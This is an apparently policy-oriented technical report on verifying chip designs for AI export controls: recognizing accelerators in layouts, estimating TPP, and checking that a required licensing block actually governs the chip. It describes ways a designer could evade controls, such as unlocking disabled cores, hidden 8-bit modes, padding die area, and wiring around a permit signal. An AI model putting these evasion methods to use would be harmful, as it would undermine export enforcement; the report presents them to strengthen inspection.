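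Language models can sometimes recover the key to a locked circuit too. Efe and colleagues locked three small circuits with 8-bit and 16-bit keys, and GPT-6.1-sol guessed the right key in 69 of 120 replies, while the Claude models did so in 6 of 150. These results are weak evidence about longer keys. An inspector also needs a working chip or the original design to confirm a guess, and a foundry has neither when the layout arrives. But if a locked chip has 200,000 copies of one block, the inspector can still see and count them, even if their exact arithmetic is uncertain without the key.

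In a related scheme, the chip works properly only after it receives a secret sequence of inputs. This hides less, because the layout includes the circuit that recognizes the sequence. Wallat and colleagues read the sequence from a reconstructed diagram of the control circuit's states. In tests by Efe and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 found the sequence in 52 of 60 replies.

**Split manufacturing** hides a chip's upper wiring from the foundry that makes its transistors. That foundry may also make the lowest wires, and a second company adds the rest. The first foundry sees what Alrahis and colleagues call a "sea of logic gates", without the connections that determine their function. But it still knows where every gate is, and because placement software puts connected gates close together, researchers have been able to guess many of the missing wires in small test circuits. The foundry can also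 count the gates, and it will notice that the upper layers are missing, so a designer can't use this method secretly. The method also requires a second factory that can work on the first one's wafers.

**Embedded reconfigurable logic** is an area of general-purpose circuitry, similar to the commercial chips known as FPGAs. Its function depends on a file loaded later, so the layout doesn't reveal it. The basic element is a small table that stores an output for every combination of inputs. A table with four inputs holds 16 bits and can represent any of 65,536 functions. When the designer submits the layout for manufacture, all the tables look the same, and the designer may not have written the file yet.

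Karadağ and colleagues cite several successful attacks on the encryption that protects FPGA configuration files, though no public, peer-reviewed tool can turn an arbitrary file into a netlist. These attacks don't help a foundry that has only the layout, but it can measure the reconfigurable area and estimate how much computing would fit. If a circuit needs 20 times as much area in reconfigurable logic as in fixed gates, 100 square millimeters of reconfigurable logic can hold a circuit that would take 5 square millimeters of fixed gates. Hiding an entire accelerator this way would waste a lot of area, but even a small reconfigurable area could affect how other parts of the chip work, including a governance block.

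### Requiring the key or the source code

A government could respond by requiring designers to disclose whatever they have withheld. The foundry rule doesn't require keys or source code, but a new rule could. It would be easy to enforce in one respect, because the foundry could refuse to make the masks, and therefore the chips, until the inspector had everything.

Source code would help the most, because the inspector could check it instead of reconstructing it. Software would extract the netlist from the layout and prove that it does the same thing as the code. Chip designers already use such proofs to check that synthesis hasn't changed their designs. In Efe and colleagues' tests, the two final proofs for each circuit took a median of two seconds and never more than about four minutes. The software would have to check a full-size chip in parts, and the designer would need to say which registers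 correspond to which lines of code. The proof would fail if the designer matched them wrongly or submitted code for a different chip, so the inspector wouldn't have to trust the designer.

The proof covers only what the code does. A designer could call a matrix multiplier a video filter, and the code would still match the layout. Someone has to read the code and judge what the chip is for, although this is much easier than starting with individual gates. The designer may also be unable to hand over all the code, since vendors of ready-made blocks often don't share theirs. Those vendors would have to give it to the inspector directly.

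Keys are harder to verify because the inspector can insert the disclosed key into the netlist and repeat the proof, but the designer could load a different one later. In most locked circuits, a wrong key produces a chip that doesn't work properly, which limits what a dishonest designer could gain by switching keys. Testing a few finished chips would be a further check. With split manufacturing, the inspector would need to get the upper layers from the second company and analyze both parts together.

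Disclosure is least useful for reconfigurable logic, because the designer can disclose one configuration file and later load another. A law could require the chip to accept only files that an authority has approved, but the inspector would then have to verify the circuit that enforces this. A simpler rule would limit the reconfigurable area, or have the foundry assume that it contains as much computing as would fit, similar to BIS's presumption for advanced chips. Either version would hurt some honest designers, who use reconfigurable logic to fix mistakes or add features after the chip is made.

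## Deciding whether a design is an AI accelerator

An inspector who knows what every circuit on a chip does still has to decide whether the chip is an AI accelerator and whether it needs a license, and the answers can differ. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which the company described in 2017, ran only neural networks, but its TPP was about 730, far below the thresholds in entry 3A090. Conversely, BIS lists graphics processors, vision processors and field-programmable chips among the products that 3A090 can cover, so a chip with a high enough TPP is controlled whatever its designer calls it.

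The physical signs of an accelerator help an inspector pick out the layouts that need a performance estimate, and judge whether the designer's description is plausible. The estimate depends on several facts that aren't in the layout, some of which can change after the chip leaves the factory.

### Signs an inspector would look for

| Sign | How visible it is in a layout | Lawful chips that share it |
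|---|---|---|
| Large arrays of multiply-accumulate units | The repetition is obvious, but the inspector has to analyze one unit to confirm that it multiplies | Graphics processors, radio chips, FPGAs |
| A large share of on-chip memory | Easy to measure | Server processors, network switches, graphics processors |
| HBM interfaces | Easy to recognize and count | Some network chips, FPGAs and supercomputer processors |
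| Fast links between dies | Easy to find, but what they will connect to is unknown | Server processors, network chips, FPGAs |
| Large die | The foundry knows the exact size | Graphics processors, server processors, network switches |

If the file stores a repeated core as a named cell, software only has to count the copies. Even if the designer flattened the file, so that every shape is stored separately, the same pattern recurs at regular intervals. In many accelerators, the multiply-accumulate units form a grid, and each unit passes numbers to its neighbors over short wires. The grid in Google's first TPU has 256 rows and 256 columns and fills about a quarter of the die.

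On-chip memory stands out in a layout because it consists of millions of copies of a tiny cell that usually comes from the foundry. At TSMC's 7-nanometer node, the smallest cell stores one bit and covers about 0.027 square micrometers. The cells for 100 megabytes therefore cover about 22 square millimeters, not counting the circuits that read and write them. Server processors and network switches also have large memories, so the position of the memory is better evidence of an accelerator than the amount. Much of an accelerator's memory sits right beside its multipliers to keep them supplied with numbers.

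An HBM interface is a block at the edge of the die with thousands of connection points, whose arrangement must suit the memory stack next to it. It carries 1,024 bits of data at a time, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4. Links to other dies are also at the edges. The inspector can count these links and estimate how much data they carry, but the customer decides later what to attach to them.

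### Lawful chips that look similar

Some lookalikes are easy to rule out. A Bitcoin mining chip could resemble an accelerator because it contains hundreds of copies of one circuit. But the circuit only adds, shifts and compares bits, and the chip has almost no memory. A network switch may have a huge die, a lot of memory and more fast links than any accelerator, and some network chips use HBM to store waiting packets. But network chips have few multipliers, because forwarding a packet takes hardly any arithmetic.

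Video chips mostly multiply by fixed numbers, and synthesis software reduces each of those multiplications to a few additions. An AI accelerator needs full multipliers that accept any two numbers. Radio chips resemble accelerators more closely, because a base station that aims its signal at many phones at once multiplies matrices, much as a neural network does. But radio signals consist of complex numbers, so the multipliers tend to come in groups of three or four that share adders. The chip also has circuits for decoding radio signals, which an accelerator doesn't need.

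FPGAs, which have many lawful uses in telecommunications and elsewhere, combine several of the signs of an AI accelerator. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) notes that modern FPGAs have dedicated arithmetic blocks and on-chip memory alongside their general-purpose logic. One of AMD's largest has about 12,000 of these blocks, but an AI accelerator can easily have ten times as many multiplication units.

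Supercomputer processors may also have both HBM and large multiplier arrays. Number formats can help distinguish them from AI accelerators, because scientific simulations usually need 64-bit numbers. According to Tom's Hardware, the Ascend 910 supports only 8-bit integers and 16-bit floating-point numbers, which makes it suitable for neural networks but poorly suited to simulations.

Graphics processors are the hardest case because many of them are also AI accelerators. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 5,300. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) points out that the US restricts exports of the card to China because it exceeds the performance thresholds. Nvidia uses the same die design in the L40S, a data-center card. An inspector who found circuits for drawing triangles and driving a monitor in the layout could correctly conclude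 that it belongs to a graphics processor, but couldn't tell from them which of the two cards a given die will end up in.

Finding an accelerator on a chip doesn't prove much either, since most new phone and laptop processors contain a small one. The one in Apple's M4 performs 38 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of about 300. The inspector has to look at the accelerator's size. The number of multipliers deserves the most weight of the five signs, because it separates accelerators from more of the lookalikes than the others do and is also needed to calculate TPP. Counting multipliers would fail for an accelerator that has none. Some neural networks restrict their weights to −1, 0 and 1, so a chip built only for them could use addition and subtraction instead.

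### A die near the threshold

Suppose a layout has 32 identical cores, each with 4,096 multiply-accumulate units for 16-bit numbers, on a die of 665 square millimeters. The area is the published figure for Huawei's 910B, but the rest is only an illustration. The die has 32 × 4,096, or 131,072, units. If each completes one operation per clock cycle at 1.0 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second), the chip performs about 131 trillion multiply-accumulates per second:

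TPP = 2 × 131.072 × 16 ≈ 4,194

Performance density = 4,194 / 665 ≈ 6.3

The TPP is below 4,800, but the density is above 5.92, so the chip is in 3A090.a if it is for data centers. At 0.9 GHz, the TPP is about 3,775 and the density about 5.7, which puts the same chip in 3A090.b.

| Clock speed | TPP | Performance density | If for data centers | If for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GHz | 2,097 | 3.15 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |
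| 0.9 GHz | 3,775 | 5.68 | 3A090.b | Outside 3A090 |
| 1.0 GHz | 4,194 | 6.31 | 3A090.a | Outside 3A090 |
| 1.2 GHz | 5,033 | 7.57 | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The boundary between 3A090.a and 3A090.b is at a clock speed of about 0.939 GHz, and the layout doesn't determine whether the chip will run above or below it. A datasheet from an authorized designer overcomes the foundry rule's presumption if it gives the speed as 0.9 GHz, but not if it gives 1.0 GHz. BIS also offers a license exception for data-center chips in 3A090.b that it doesn't offer for those in 3A090.a.

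The foundry can at least estimate the circuit's maximum clock speed. Static timing analysis, a routine step in chip design, adds up the delays of the gates and wires along each path between two registers. A signal normally has to finish its path before the next clock cycle begins, so if the slowest path takes 0.8 nanoseconds, the clock can run at up to 1.25 GHz. At that speed the example chip would have a TPP of about 5,243 and fall under 3A090.a for any use.

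This estimate can be wrong in either direction. Designers deliberately give some slow paths two or more cycles. They keep a file of these exceptions, and software without that file will underestimate the chip's speed. The delays also depend on voltage and temperature, so an owner who raises the voltage and improves the cooling can often exceed the calculated speed.

Power consumption rises faster than clock speed, so an honest designer may prefer a slower, more efficient chip, and a stated speed below the highest possible one isn't evidence of fraud. A government could instead classify chips by their highest possible speed. Designers would then gain nothing by understating the clock speed, but the rule would also restrict some chips that their owners would never run that fast.

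A designer can also get below the density threshold without making a false statement, by adding empty silicon to the die. BIS divides the TPP by the whole area of the logic die, including any unused part. If the designer keeps the clock at 1.0 GHz but enlarges the die from 665 to 709 square millimeters, the density drops below 5.92. An inspector would easily notice the extra 44 square millimeters, but the rule as written doesn't forbid them.

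### Disabled cores, number formats and firmware

Nvidia sells the A100 with only 108 of its 128 main processing blocks switched on, so an inspector who assumed that all of them were on would overestimate its TPP by almost a fifth. In the example die running at 1.0 GHz, switching off two of the 32 cores reduces the TPP to 3,932 and the density to 5.913, just under the limit.

Manufacturers typically switch off cores by blowing fuses in the circuit after testing the die. The inspector can find the fuses in the layout and work out what they control, but cannot tell which ones the manufacturer will blow. Blowing a fuse is permanent, but another circuit may be able to override it. In 2009, owners of some AMD Phenom II processors found that a motherboard setting would switch disabled cores back on.

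Nvidia has openly used such limits to comply with export rules. After the US restricted the A100 and H100 in 2022, the company sold the A800 and H800 in China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes their chips as basically identical to those in the A100 and H100, except that both export versions exchange data with other chips more slowly and the H800 also has reduced 64-bit performance. An inspector probably could not have predicted from the layout which version a die would become.

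Firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, can also limit performance, but it is easier to change than a fuse. In 2021, Nvidia made some of its graphics cards slower at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum so that more of them would go to gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by the following year mining software could get around it on most of the others. The limit was difficult to build because it had to slow mining without slowing games. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argues that a lock that applies to every kind of work would probably be simpler. The mining case therefore doesn't show that all firmware limits fail, but it is a good reason for a foundry to test one before accepting it as permanent.

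An inspector who mistook a bfloat16 unit for an 8-bit integer unit would calculate half its true TPP. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit number format common in AI. Both units contain an 8-by-8-bit multiplier, but the bfloat16 unit also has circuitry for exponents, which set the scale of each number. An inspector who overlooked that circuitry would put 8 bits into the TPP formula instead of 16.

Many units also handle several formats. A unit that performs one 16-bit operation per cycle can often perform two at 8 bits, which leaves the TPP unchanged. But a multiplier for 16-bit integers contains enough circuitry for four 8-bit multiplications, and a designer could add the wiring to do all four at once. Such units would double the example die's TPP at 0.9 GHz from 3,775 to 7,550. A thorough inspector could find the wiring in the layout, but a designer who wanted to hide this mode could leave it out of the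 datasheet and switch it on later.

### Several dies in one package

The TPP of a package is the sum of the TPPs of its dies. If the dies are identical, the density stays the same because the area grows in proportion. At 0.5 GHz, a single copy of the example die is outside 3A090 even if it is for data centers. A package with two has a TPP of 4,194 and a density of 3.15, which puts it in 3A090.b. A package with four has a TPP of 8,389 and is in 3A090.a.

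The packager's transistor count partly addresses this risk, but only for designers who need one. For an authorized designer with a datasheet, the links between dies may be the foundry's only sign that several could be packaged together. If a die has no such links, combining several in one package brings little benefit over mounting them separately. If it has them, the foundry can calculate the TPP for two dies, four dies and so on, and ask the designer which of these products it plans to make. It should also ask about any unused links, since a designer may honestly plan a single-die product now and a larger one later.

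### Testing the first finished chips

Designers usually order a small first batch to check for faults before they commit to volume production. The foundry could hold back the main order until someone has measured these chips. A refusal at that point would be expensive because the designer has already paid for a set of masks, but the foundry would have made very few forbidden chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already required performance tests for another purpose. In January 2026, it agreed to consider individual license applications to send certain accelerators, such as Nvidia's H200, to China if they have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must verify the chips' specifications. The laboratory knows what to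 expect because the chips come from well-known companies with public datasheets. A laboratory testing an unknown designer's first chips would be looking for features that the designer may not have disclosed.

The tester would first find which cores respond, then run matrix multiplications in every number format the circuit appears to support, and raise the clock speed in steps until errors appear. Combining the results with the unit count from the layout gives a much better TPP estimate than either source alone. The tests also show whether the stated clock speed is a physical limit or only a setting.

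The tester should calculate the TPP from the number of working units and the clock speed, and use a test program only to confirm that the units work as expected. The program's measured speed would understate the TPP, because multipliers spend some of their time waiting for data. At 1.0 GHz, the example chip has a theoretical peak of 262 trillion operations per second. If a test program reached 215 trillion, or 82 percent, the resulting TPP would be 3,440 and the density 5.2, which would wrongly put the chip in 3A090.b.

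Testing requires software that can run on the chip, and at first only the designer has any. The tester can check this software against the layout, for example by asking why a program uses 30 cores when the layout has 32. If nobody outside the design company can write programs for the chip, the designer could supply software that never uses the chip's fastest mode.

A test also covers only the chips and settings the laboratory receives. The designer could submit samples with 30 active cores and later switch on all 32, replace the firmware, or change the number of dies in the package. Testing random samples from later production would help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests testing a small number of randomly selected chips to confirm that they implement the design inspectors evaluated. The foundry could also blow the fuses itself before it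 ships the wafers, if the inspector has confirmed that no other circuit can override them. Laboratory tests cannot establish whether the customer will sell the chip to data centers.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have published

No published test appears to measure how well people or software can recognize AI accelerators from layouts, netlists or die photographs. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that inspectors could infer a chip's performance from its design or a teardown, and proposes monitoring the world's chip production this way under an international agreement. This seems right for some characteristics, such as the number of multipliers, but Scher doesn't test it. As the 0.9 GHz example shows, inspectors could count the multipliers accurately and still not know whether the chip is an AI accelerator.

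The closest experiments deal with smaller circuits. *Inspector* (2026) combines a language model with image-recognition networks to identify analog circuits, such as filters and voltage regulators, from pictures of their layouts. *EVHA* (2022) describes a system that recognizes individual cells in microscope images of a chip to find malicious changes.

*A Deep Learning-Based FPGA Function Block Detection Method* (2020) is closer to the problem of recognizing a chip's purpose. It converts FPGA configuration files into images and trains a neural network to find cryptographic circuits in them. The full dataset has 18,286 files implementing 15 encryption algorithms. The researchers randomly split 10,047 files, covering 13 of these algorithms, into the main training and test sets at a ratio of 4 to 1. Both sets therefore contain versions of the same algorithms, all built for a single FPGA model,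 so a good score wouldn't show that the network could recognize an unfamiliar design.

A similar experiment for accelerators could start with open-source designs. Nvidia has published the code of an accelerator called NVDLA, and researchers at Berkeley have published Gemmini, a program that generates accelerators of different sizes. Open-source graphics processors, radio circuits, video decoders, network switches and mining circuits could serve as the lawful chips. Free software can turn all of this code into layouts for an academic imitation of a 7-nanometer process. The experimenters would remove the names and keep whole families of designs out of the training set, so that the test included accelerators unlike any used in training.

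The software, or a team of engineers, would have to report the number of multipliers, their bit lengths and the TPP at a stated clock speed, as well as a verdict on the chip's purpose. These figures would show whether a wrong verdict came from a miscount or a misjudgment. Another team should try to disguise accelerators, for example by breaking up the grid or mixing in unrelated circuits, and measure how much slower and larger the disguise makes the chip. The method would still be useful if an accelerator could escape detection only by becoming three times slower.

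The method should be tested on a large sample of lawful chips. If it flags none of 300 representative lawful designs, its false alarm rate is probably below 1 percent, but that could still mean dozens of false alarms a year at a foundry with thousands of products. Open-source designs are much smaller than commercial accelerators, and a few hundred variants of the same dozen circuits wouldn't be representative.

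If its contracts allowed it, a foundry could run a far better version on its own archive and publish only the error rates. TSMC, for example, could compare its estimates with the datasheets of the many publicly sold chips it has made. Its archive also includes the die it made for Sophgo, so it could check whether the method would have flagged that order.

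## Checking that a required control circuit is present and works

A governance block is a circuit that a law or agreement would require, unlike a hidden accelerator, which an inspector looks for because it shouldn't be on the chip. A dishonest designer would want to leave the block out, weaken it or make sure it controls nothing. No US law requires such a block yet, and the bill that comes closest would let chip companies comply without one.

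### What Congress is considering

That bill is the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. By July, the act was due to go into a package of changes to the Senate's annual defense bill, according to a news report in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026).

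On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills that his committee's members want in the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that no further approvals were needed after Scott's and that the final text could appear within days. Congress had not passed the defense bill by 5 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), one advocate of the measures put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at no more than 65 percent.

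Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June for the House defense bill, is a detailed version of the act. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-center AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software, periodic audits at the customer's site, or statements from a trusted American owner that it still has all its chips.

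Huizenga's text also limits what the department must require. The department doesn't have to require a kill switch, a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, or any mechanism from a foundry that didn't design the chip. It may still be allowed to, however, and it could require "enhanced" mechanisms after a study due two years after enactment. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates from the similar March version that these might not apply until about four years after the act passes. If the act ever makes a circuit compulsory, it will probably do so through the clause on enhanced mechanisms, and the duty will fall on the designer. Foundries could still have to supply information, because the department could ask anyone involved in making a chip to help it keep a record of where each one is.

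The bill has become looser over time. Rehman points out that the original gave the department 180 days to require the first mechanisms. Later versions give it a year. The March version required companies to report chips that a mechanism couldn't account for, but Huizenga's June text only allows the department to require such reports.

### Why checking a chip's location needs no new circuit

The best-known mechanism is a ping. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can't be farther away than

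distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer.

Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update to add location verification, since its chips already have the hardware to communicate, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) retells an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Nvidia has since announced that cloud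 companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Foster's account therefore seems plausible, although Nvidia hasn't confirmed it.

In the September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judge pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, to be the most robust and feasible way to locate chips. They also think the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. One weakness is that if a smuggler can extract a chip's key, a computer in an approved country can answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences instead. They identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy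 in small-scale tests.

A foundry has little to inspect as long as the mechanism is firmware, but that would change if a government adopted one of the proposals for limiting what a chip does. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* from RAND and *Secure, Governable Chips* from the Center for a New American Security, both published in 2024, describe these proposals. With offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid license, which is a file that an authority signs to allow a certain amount of use. With a fixed set, a chip exchanges data at full speed only with approved partners, so its owner can't connect thousands of chips into one large system.

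An offline-licensing block is one example of a control circuit that could be required. It checks the license, counts down the remaining use, and has one output wire, called *permit*, which is on while the license is valid. To enforce the requirement, a foundry would need to know whether the block is present, whether it is genuine, and whether it controls the rest of the chip.

### Comparing the block with a certified layout

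The first two questions are easiest to answer if the authority has specified every polygon in the block. The foundry's software can then lay the certified layout over the customer's and report every area that only one of them covers. If the block is genuine, there are no such areas. The software has to try up to eight orientations, since designers rotate and mirror blocks. It doesn't need names or labels, so it also works on a flattened file.

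A certified layout suits only one manufacturing process, because each process has its own geometric rules. The authority would need a separate version for every process used for AI chips. The foundry also has to compare the submitted shapes with the certified layout before it prepares the masks, because mask preparation slightly distorts the shapes to make up for the way light blurs small patterns. After that, an exact match is no longer possible.

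An inspector should also check what surrounds the block. Wires from the rest of the chip may pass over it on higher layers, and a single extra plug could connect one of them to a wire inside. If the software compares only the shapes in the block's named cell, it will miss a plug that belongs to a different cell. It is safer to compare everything within the block's outline, on every layer, and allow extra shapes only where the certified layout leaves room for them.

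### Proving that two circuits behave alike

Many designers would rather receive the block as code and synthesize it with the rest of the chip, so that it fits the space they have. The layout then differs each time, so the inspector has to extract the block's netlist and prove that it behaves like a reference (formal equivalence checking).

The software first pairs each register in the customer's block with one in the reference. A register's next value depends on the inputs, *x*, and on the current contents of all the registers, *s*. If *f* is this function in the reference and *g* is the one in the customer's netlist, the software searches for a case in which they differ:

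f(x, s) XOR g(x, s) = 1

If an equivalence checker can prove that the two circuits never differ in any output or next register value when given the same inputs and register values, and both start in the same state, they will always behave alike. They can still use different gates. For example, (a AND b) OR (a AND c) takes three gates and a AND (b OR c) takes two, but they give the same result for all eight combinations of a, b and c.

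Ordinary testing would probably miss a hidden trigger. Suppose a designer has altered the block to accept any license that contains a particular 64-bit number. At a billion tries per second, a tester would need up to 585 years to find the number. The proof software can usually calculate it from the extra gates. A designer could protect the number with a cryptographic function that the software can't reverse, but then the software couldn't complete the proof, and the foundry could refuse the chip for that reason alone.

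Most large chips have a test mode that links their registers into long chains, so that the factory can load values into them and read them out. Engineers often run equivalence checks with this mode switched off, because the test circuits aren't in the original code. But anyone who can enter test mode on a finished chip might be able to read a secret key or write a false license into the registers. The proof therefore has to cover test mode too, or the inspector has to confirm that the factory can disable it permanently.

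Equivalence checking also treats gates as perfect switches. It doesn't cover analog parts such as a random-number generator, and it can't show whether somebody could work out the key by measuring the block's power consumption.

### A perfect copy that governs nothing

Both methods stop at the edge of the block. Suppose a chip has a single core, which computes whenever a wire called *run* is on. Software turns on another wire, *request*, when it has work for the core. Three designers submit chips with identical copies of the certified block:

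| Designer | Circuit that starts the core | What happens without a license |
|---|---|---|
| A | run = request AND permit | The core stops |
| B | run = request | The core works as usual |
| C | run = request AND (permit OR debug) | The core stops unless firmware turns on *debug* |

In B's chip, *permit* connects only to a register that software can read. The block checks licenses, counts down and turns *permit* off on time, but the core keeps running. All three chips pass the layout comparison and the equivalence check.

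To tell them apart, the inspector sets *permit* to 0 in the chip's netlist and uses software to try to prove that *run* can never be 1. The proof succeeds for A. For B, the software returns a counterexample in which *request* is 1, and for C it returns one in which *request* and *debug* are both 1. C's chip is more dangerous than B's because its core would stop as it should in a laboratory test. C may explain that *debug* is only for factory use and that a fuse disables it. The inspector then has to include the fuse in the proof and find out who will blow it.

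On a full-size chip, the software would set *permit* to 0 and trace the effects from gate to gate. An AND gate with a 0 at one input always outputs 0, which may fix the output of the next gate. This takes little computation per gate, so it should be feasible even for billions of gates. Some gates' outputs will still be able to change, because the chip has to start up and receive its license before the block permits anything else.

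The inspector can calculate an upper limit on the harm from gates that stay active without permission, even without knowing what they are for. Suppose the imaginary processor has 200,000 multiply-accumulate units of 600 gates each, and 6 million gates stay active without permission. Those gates could form at most 10,000 units, or 5 percent of the total. At the same clock speed and bit length, the unlicensed chip would have a TPP of at most 240, compared with 4,800 for the licensed one. If the designer routes *permit* through reconfigurable logic, the software has to allow for anything the designer might load there later, so the proof will correctly fail.

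The block's inputs also need checking, because a designer can defeat a genuine block by feeding it the wrong signals.

| Connection | What the inspector has to confirm | What a dishonest connection would do |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Nobody can stop the block's clock while the cores run | The countdown stops and the license never expires |
| Reset | A reset doesn't restore used-up time | The owner resets the block every day |
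| Usage signal | It comes from the cores that do the work | The block counts an idle core |
| Key storage | Only the block can read it | Firmware copies the key to another device |
| Power supply | The cores can't run while the block is off | The owner cuts the block's power while *permit* is stuck on |

These checks use established techniques, and chip companies already run similar proofs on their own security circuits. But nobody appears to have published a demonstration that checks a complete AI accelerator from its layout alone. The hardest part may be finding every circuit that can do substantial computation, including any that the designer has hidden outside the declared cores. Counting the gates that stay active is a crude way to find them and might flag many chips from honest designers, especially chips that combine a licensed accelerator with ordinary processor cores.

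### How well researchers find unwanted changes

Research on hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes hidden in a chip, gives some idea of how reliable a comparison with a reference can be. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared electron-microscope images of four chips with their layouts. The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer generations of manufacturing. The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so one team made small changes to the layout files instead. The other team had to find where the chips and files no longer matched, without knowing the changes.

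The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, including all of those at 90, 65 and 40 nanometers, and missed three at 28. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, roughly one for every 3,000. At that rate, a certified block with 100,000 cells would produce about 33 false alarms, which an engineer could look through in a day or two. A chip with 4.5 billion gates, the rough estimate for Nvidia's A100, would produce 1.5 million false alarms.

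These results are encouraging for checking a small block, but they come from older chips. Even the generation with the smallest features, of the four tested, used flat transistors, and all three misses were in that generation. Karadağ and colleagues found little public work on anything newer.

A foundry inspecting a customer's file is in a much better position than the searchers were, because it compares one file with another and doesn't depend on microscope images. Comparing files also helps against one of the stealthiest known Trojans. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed that an attacker can fix a transistor permanently on or off by changing only the impurities in the silicon, without altering the shapes of the wires or gates. This change is hard to see in ordinary microscope images, but in a layout file the areas that receive each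 impurity are polygons like any others, so a comparison would find the difference.

Image comparison can still show whether the foundry made the layout that the inspector approved. An inspector who doesn't trust the foundry would have to pick chips at random and examine the block in each.

Because the searchers had a reference, they could investigate any difference from it without having to understand the circuits. Without a reference, an inspector has to decide whether unusual logic is malicious, which is hard because legitimate chips contain so much of it. Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan tried this in *FANCI* (2013) by looking for wires that almost never affect a circuit's output, as would be expected in a trigger that responds to only one number. Their method flagged the Trojans in the public examples they tested. A year later, in *DeTrust*, Zhang, Yuan and Xu spread the trigger over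 several clock cycles so that each wire looked ordinary, and the method no longer found it.

The presence and authenticity checks are easy because a certified governance block comes with a reference to compare against. The rest of the customer's chip has no reference, so it is harder to check. The effectiveness check avoids some of this difficulty because it tests only one property, that the cores stop when *permit* is off, and software can try to prove that property even for a new design.

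### Inspecting the customer's block or inserting one

If designers build the block themselves, the foundry has to inspect every version. The foundry could instead insert a certified block, much as it already inserts other vendors' finished blocks that designers see only in outline.

| | Designer supplies the block | Foundry inserts a certified block |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must do | Hand over the block's code, mark its boundaries and say which registers match the reference | Reserve the space and connect the block as instructed |
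| Is the block present? | Inspector searches for it | Foundry puts it there |
| Is it genuine? | Equivalence proof for each design | Foundry compares it once with the certified file |
| Does it govern the chip? | Proof on the whole chip | Proof on the whole chip |
| If the block has a flaw | Possibly one company's chips | Every chip with that version |
| New manufacturing process | Designer synthesizes the code again | Authority must certify a new layout first |

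Insertion is better if the foundry is trustworthy, because the designer cannot alter the block. The inspector also does not have to find the boundary of a block whose gates the synthesis software has mixed with neighboring ones. However, the authority must have the certified layout ready when designers start work on a new process, perhaps two years before the first chips, and any delay holds up the whole industry.

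Designers would also have to accept a circuit they can't fully see in their product, and their customers may object even more. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks could make American chips less secure, and a block that can stop a chip is a much more attractive target for attackers. The authority could meet part of this objection by publishing the block's code and letting anyone run the equivalence proof against the certified layout. Publishing the code wouldn't weaken a well-designed block, because only its keys need to stay secret.

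Neither arrangement establishes whether the block controls the chip. An inserted block could be B's perfect copy as easily as one the designer drew could. The authority could make the block harder to bypass by giving it a function the chip needs. For instance, it could certify an HBM interface with the licensing circuit inside, so that data from the memory passes only while *permit* is on. To avoid it, a designer would have to add a second interface, which an inspector would notice. This wouldn't stop a chip like Groq's, which keeps all its data in memory on the die.

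The foundry would have to repeat the whole-chip proof for every revision, because changing one metal layer is enough to cut the *permit* wire.

### What firmware can change later

A governance block would probably contain its own small processor, because checking signatures and reading licenses is much easier in software. The layout shows the processor but may not show the program. If the program is in read-only memory, the foundry makes its ones and zeros as part of the circuit, and an inspector can read them from the polygons and compare them with the certified version. If the chip loads the program from outside, the designer can replace it after the inspection.

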